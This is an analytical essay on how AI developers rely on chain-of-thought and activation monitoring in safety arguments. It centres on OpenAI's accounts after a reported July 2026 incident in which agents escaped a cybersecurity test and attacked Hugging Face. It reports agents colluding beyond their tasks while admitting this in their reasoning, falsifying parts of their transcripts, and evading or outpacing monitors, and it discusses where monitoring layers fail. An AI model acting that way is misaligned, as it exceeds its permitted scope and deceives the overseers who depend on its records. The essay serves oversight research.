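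Anwar and colleagues partly answer the objection. Their training uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad behavior, so it doesn't directly reward a model for looking harmless. On the science questions, they found no meaningful rise in the model's control over its reasoning once they accounted for length. But they acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to conceal its reasoning selectively. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, shows that informative reasoning is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because a monitor may fail to extract the information or use it well.

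A developer can reduce the problem by keeping training and evidence separate. If it rewards a model for a monitorability score, or picks the training run with the best score, that score is no longer independent evidence for the safety case. The developer needs other tests, with monitors and kinds of misbehavior that were not used in training. It must also re-estimate the number of harmful attempts, since the method changes what a model does as well as what it writes.

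### Proposals for the whole industry

In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo argue that the burden of keeping reasoning readable creates a coordination problem. Everyone might benefit from readable reasoning, but no company wants to be the only one to bear that burden. Voluntary agreements may be enough if the burden is small, and laws or international agreements may be necessary if it is large. In either case, they recommend that developers publish monitorability results with each model and that governments prepare ways to verify compliance. They also want outside researchers to work on monitoring new architectures, in case efforts to preserve the current ones fail.

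The Frontier Model Forum likewise recommends common standards for measuring monitorability and wants it to be a key metric in decisions about development and deployment. Using it this way would risk repeating the problem with trained reasoning on a larger scale. If a release depends on a published score, developers have a reason to train for the score, so evaluators would need tests the developers haven't seen.

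OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) proposes shared standards that would require developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern monitorability, but OpenAI has not specified the threshold or what evidence would pass it. A working standard would also have to specify who reviews that evidence and who can order a pause.

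## How do AI developers use monitoring in their safety arguments?

A developer can make monitoring its main reason for believing that an AI system is safe, count it as one of several safeguards, or cite its results as evidence that the system behaves well. OpenAI published five accounts of its safeguards between August and December 2026, after its agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. These accounts mostly treat monitoring as one of several safeguards, and the last one cites monitoring results as evidence of good behavior.

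### OpenAI's accounts, August to December 2026

The model mainly responsible for the July breakout was running without monitoring. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, announced expanded chain-of-thought monitoring, tighter security for research and more work on alignment. According to Constantin, the new monitoring system runs activation classifiers on every token and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and, since August 7, for all use of Astra with tools.

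These figures describe speed, cost and coverage. The cost shows that OpenAI takes monitoring seriously, but it doesn't show what share of harmful attempts the monitor catches. A thirty-minute delay would have been short enough in July, when the agents' activity went on for days, but it would be too long for an agent that can delete a database in a second.

The coverage rule fixes the most obvious failure in the July incident. The model that drove the incident was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rule would presumably have applied to it. But the rule depends on OpenAI's estimate of each model's capability, and a wrong estimate left the July model unmonitored. If OpenAI rated a dangerous model just below Sol, that model could also go unmonitored.

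The September guidelines concern whether to continue training a model. OpenAI groups them under technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents. Unlike a safety case for release, a safety case for training has to cover a model that changes while the case is in force. A catch rate measured before the run may be out of date halfway through, even if the developer doesn't change the monitor.

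In October OpenAI described its monitoring system as having five successive stages: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI tests the system on past incidents and simulated attacks, and has red teams try to defeat it.

How much such a sequence catches depends heavily on what each layer reads. Suppose the probes catch 90% of harmful runs, and the reviewer and the investigative agent each recognize 95% of the harmful runs they see. If each layer sees only what the previous one flagged, the three together catch 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 81%. If all three read every run and an alarm from any one is enough, they catch 99.98%, assuming their misses are independent. The second arrangement would cost far more and produce many more false alarms. A reader who knows only which layers are used can't tell which figure is closer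 to the truth.

OpenAI's November account of its defense in depth describes safeguards at three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes. During internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. During external deployment, it protects against both misuse and misalignment. Monitoring is therefore most prominent during internal deployment. The emphasis during research is on containment, which failed in July.

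OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment as one of three sources of evidence about how a model behaves, along with fixed tests and audits by people who try to provoke bad behavior. The monitoring includes simulated deployments, such as the replay of coding tasks in which Astra had fewer serious flags than its predecessor.

In November OpenAI presented monitoring as a layer that limits harm, and 15 days later as evidence that there is little harm to begin with. Both uses are reasonable, as long as a safety case that combines them accounts for their dependence on the same catch rate.

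For now, OpenAI can't base its safety argument mainly on evidence that its models behave well. In an interview quoted by the AI blog thezvi, chief executive Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". If a developer believes that its models sometimes have the wrong goals, or at least act as if they do, its argument has to depend on containing the models and catching their bad behavior.

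### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the industry association

Anthropic uses its monitor for coding agents as one layer of protection, and reports that it catches 89% of a set of dangerous commands. That rate would almost be enough for the coding company in the running example. If the agent makes ten attempts and all but 1 in 1,000 targets have backups, an 11% miss rate gives a 0.11% chance of an irreversible loss, just above the 0.1% limit. To rely on the 89% figure, the company would also have to show that its own agent's harmful commands resemble those in Anthropic's set.

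Anthropic relies less on monitoring in its arguments about models that might deliberately sabotage work. In a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, it judged the risk of sabotage to be very low but not negligible, mainly because the model did not seem to have consistent dangerous goals and probably couldn't carry out complex sabotage without being noticed. These are arguments from trustworthiness and inability, with monitoring as support. They become harder to make as models improve, so a report on a later model may have to rely more on monitoring.

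Google DeepMind came closer to making monitoring the main support for a safety argument. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework cover models that might use their reasoning to get around human control. When a model first reaches a worrying level of that ability, the framework proposes an automatic monitor on the model's explicit reasoning. Once a model can reason effectively in ways that people can't monitor, further measures may be necessary. Google also runs activation probes in the public versions of Gemini to detect users who want help with cyberattacks. Those probes are one layer of defense against misuse, and their success is little evidence that monitoring would catch a model that misbehaves on its own.

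The framework's second condition may be closer to being met. Monitorability declined with Gemini 4 Argon, and a decline like that should prompt a test of whether the model can plan something dangerous without writing out its reasoning, though the decline doesn't show that it can.

The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 brief represents the industry as a whole and is more cautious than any single company's account. It recommends that developers consider monitorability in their decisions about each model, so it treats monitorability as a condition for relying on the monitor rather than a permanent feature of AI systems. It also warned that the opportunity to monitor might not last. Eight months later, Astra's results gave that warning some support.

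All these developers need to know how often their agents attempt harm. besthub.dev's *Can AI Go Rogue?* summarizes a risk report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR catalogued 44 incidents and found that agents frequently broke rules and used deception when their tasks were hard. According to *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident*, a post on a security blog, Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that it was investigating three incidents from its cybersecurity tests that had real-world effects. A count of known incidents is a minimum, and nobody can turn it into a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents did and how many incidents the companies missed.

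### What happened in July

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the agents' first access to Hugging Face's servers to July 11. The OpenAI security alert that led to the discovery came on July 19. OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That would have been at least nine days sooner than the actual alert.

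The claim is plausible because the agents wrote a lot about what they were doing, which would give a monitor very clear evidence of their intent. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents joined the attack even though they recognized in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks.

An alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and OpenAI had a poor record of acting on earlier warnings. By OpenAI's account, an internal team noticed some of the unauthorized activity in late May, during training, but the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not understand its significance. They fixed the problems they knew about, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions another alert, from a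 cybersecurity tool, on June 27. A chain-of-thought alert on July 10 would have been at least the fourth warning. It might have been the first to quote an agent admitting that it was out of bounds, which is harder to misread than odd network traffic. But if there was only a 50% chance that someone would have stopped the tests in time after an alert, a monitor that was certain to raise the alarm would have had only a 50% chance of preventing the breach.

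The incident was also a borderline case under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and European rules. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight. The July model was for internal research only, and OpenAI had not planned to release it. A safety case limited to released products would not have covered it.

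### What the outside investigators could establish

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to study the incident. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another. OpenAI did not pay METR but provided roughly $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

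From this material, they established that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were in contact with one another, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seem to have wanted to know how the test scored them more than they wanted the answers. Some took risks with their own tasks to learn something useful to the group. A reviewer who judges each agent by its own task would find such behavior puzzling and might dismiss it as a mistake.

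Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale. This is direct evidence that altered records are a real defeater for a safety case, even if they made little difference here.

The researchers could not determine whether OpenAI's monitoring was good enough. Their review did not cover OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes, and they had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the claim about an alert a day earlier. The review also excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems, so the researchers couldn't estimate how often agents had behaved like this before.

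The researchers also couldn't read over a thousand very long transcripts themselves in a few days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their broad findings don't depend on any single transcript, but a figure such as the 7% could be inaccurate. The data was also missing some of the communication of the agents being studied.

Finally, the analysis included only agents that had made contact with the others, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched in these tests. Estimating a false-alarm rate would require running the monitor on the agents that did nothing wrong, which was not the researchers' aim.

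OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also admit that some editing decisions were affected by their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. Some commentators thought OpenAI's terms far too restrictive, and want investigators to be as independent as the US board that investigates plane crashes. The Decoder lists what METR would need for a thorough investigation: the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data to find out how often similar incidents had occurred. Those searches would provide an estimate of the number of attempts that doesn't come from the monitor's own alarms, which a safety case badly needs.

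A separate study, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), did examine the monitoring. Rein and Kaufman spent three weeks on the system as it stood on July 21 and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI was already changing the system at the time, so neither outside study shows how well the current version works.

### Why catching it afterward is weaker evidence

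OpenAI chose the July incident for its retrospective test because it already knew that something had gone wrong. It also says that, when reviewing the transcripts, it used hindsight to improve its monitor's recall (catch rate) on the kinds of behavior that had occurred. That was sensible for an investigation meant to find everything. But if the claim about the earlier alert comes from this improved monitor, the test is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch problems OpenAI didn't already know about.

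The weight-of-evidence formula from Bloomfield and Rushby's work shows how much less a success counts when the monitor was tuned on the incident it caught. Suppose a monitor tuned on the July incident has a 99% chance of catching that incident if it is good at catching new kinds of incident, and a 90% chance if it is poor at it. Catching the July incident then has a weight of (0.99 − 0.90) / (0.99 + 0.90), or about 0.05, as evidence that the monitor is good at catching new kinds. For an incident that nobody had used for tuning, the chances might be 90% and 30%, which gives a weight of 0.5. These numbers are invented, but any similar ones lead to the same conclusion, because tuning makes the monitor likely to catch the incident whether or not it is good at catching others.

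Even without tuning, this was only one incident, and a monitor that catches one incident out of one could, at 95% confidence, have a true catch rate as low as 5%. The 1,200 agents don't count as 1,200 independent tests, because they influenced one another and much of their behavior had the same origin.

The number of agents also made the incident unusually easy to catch. More than 50 agents had joined in within hours of the first message. If a monitor had a 5% chance of flagging each agent, independently, it would have had a 92% chance of flagging at least one. The same monitor would miss an agent acting alone 95% of the time, so catching a large group is little evidence that a monitor would catch a lone agent, which may be the case that worries a developer most.

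A retrospective test also tends to leave out false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, 20,000 harmless runs would have produced 400 false alarms alongside the real one. Someone looking back knows which alarm to open, but a security team in July would not have known and might have needed more than a day to reach it.

The result also may not apply to Astra. The model behind the incident wrote out its intentions at length, while Astra writes less and is far better at shaping its reasoning when instructed to. If Astra acted as the July agents did, a monitor that would have caught them might have much less to read.

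A prospective test would avoid most of these problems. OpenAI would first fix the monitor's version, its cutoff and what counts as a timely alert. A separate team would then stage incidents without telling the monitoring team, some with many agents and some with one, and record every alarm, true or false. The monitor would have to catch 29 out of 29 incidents to support a catch rate of at least 90% at 95% confidence, and the incidents would have to differ enough to count as separate tests. This is a lot of work, but not obviously too much for a company that spends a fifth extra on computing to run the monitor.

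Live catches are also stronger evidence than retrospective ones. OpenAI's monitor flagged the agent that had reached an outside chatbot without anyone first pointing it to the incident. But most misses go unnoticed, so even a long list of live catches doesn't reveal the catch rate.

### Critics and replies

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that research on safety cases for frontier AI has neglected much of what assurance engineers already know. They criticize, for example, safety cases that begin only at deployment and evidence presented without an argument connecting it to the claim.

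OpenAI's September guidelines partly answer the first complaint, because they call for documentation before training continues. The second complaint still applies to accounts like those of October and November. A list of layers is evidence that a company has safeguards, but to make a safety argument, the company would have to name a harm, state how likely it is to get past all the layers, and explain why the tests support that figure.

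OpenAI says it is hard to be as rigorous as aviation or nuclear power because each new level of AI capability brings emergent complexity. This is a fair reason for wide safety margins and frequent revision, but a weaker one for leaving the safety argument unstated, because developers can write down an uncertain argument and mark where they have doubts. Established safety practice is most useful when engineers don't fully understand a system, since it requires them to say which parts they are guessing about.

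Other critics doubt the evidence about the monitors. OpenAI reported that an earlier monitor for its internal coding agents had flagged everything that employees reported on their own, and more. This provides some independent check, but one reader objected that it was a low bar, because what employees happen to notice is probably also easy for a monitor to detect. The reader asked how well the monitor did against behavior designed to evade it. OpenAI's side replied that a model would first have to plan the evasion, and that monitors should detect the planning because the company's models seemed easy to monitor and unable to control their reasoning.

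That reply was reasonable at the time, but it is less convincing now because it depends on two properties that OpenAI later measured in Astra and found much weakened. OpenAI's more recent answers don't rely on the text alone. Activation probes work whether or not the model writes anything, and the October account has a section on how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide. How well the probes make up for missing text has to be tested, ideally on the cases where the written reasoning reveals nothing.

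A third objection is that developers keep correcting the misbehavior they observe, so their models will come to look aligned whether or not they are. The counterargument is that monitoring, though imperfect, catches enough misbehavior to put some limit on the gap between how aligned a model looks and how aligned it is. Both sides may be right. To say how large the gap could be, developers need to know how often monitoring misses the kind of misbehavior that survives their corrections, and a miss rate measured on old incidents doesn't give them that.

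One critic also observed that OpenAI's system cards don't use monitoring to argue that a model meets the company's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Constantin reports that OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. If monitoring gets a formal role in the new version, the company will have to state what the monitor must achieve.

### Miss rates, overlap and expiry

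The documents give monitoring different roles and support them with different kinds of information:

| Document | Role of monitoring | Figure or rule | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Layer | Alert within 30 minutes; about 20% more computing; required for models at Sol's level and above | Speed, cost and coverage |
| OpenAI, September | Part of the case for continuing to train | Safety documentation before a frontier run continues | Renewal |
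| OpenAI, October | Several layers in sequence | Recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits and red teams | Test methods |
| OpenAI, November | One layer among several | Safeguards assigned to research, internal use and release | Structure |
| OpenAI, December | Evidence of behavior | Monitoring results beside fixed tests and audits | Sources of evidence |
| Anthropic's coding monitor | Layer | Blocks 89% of a set of dangerous commands | Catch rate |
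| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | Main safeguard at a first threshold | More measures once a model can reason in ways people can't monitor | Expiry |

Only Anthropic's figure is a catch rate that could be used in the expected-harm formula, and it covers one monitor and one set of commands. The audit of transparency at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found a similar gap in their disclosures.

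None of the figures in the table shows how often the layers miss the same cases. OpenAI is well placed to measure this because it already has recorded incidents and simulated attacks. It could run every layer on all of them, including those that an earlier layer would have filtered out, and publish the share that all layers missed. Readers would learn more from that number than from a description of each layer.

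Developers have made more progress on expiry conditions. A requirement for new documentation before a run continues works as an expiry condition if the documentation includes new measurements and someone can refuse to continue. Google DeepMind's condition is more targeted because it concerns the specific change that would defeat a monitor of written reasoning. However, a developer needs a good test to notice when a model has changed in that way.

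Developers may eventually be able to use perplexity to decide when to remeasure a monitor's catch rate. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, the company has decided to publish how its models' perplexity has changed over time, and suggests using perplexity with other tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold. Lower perplexity goes with more unwritten reasoning, so an old catch rate may no longer hold once perplexity falls. A developer could state in its safety case that the monitor's figures lapse once a new base model's perplexity falls below a set value, and that the model may not run unsupervised until someone has measured them again.
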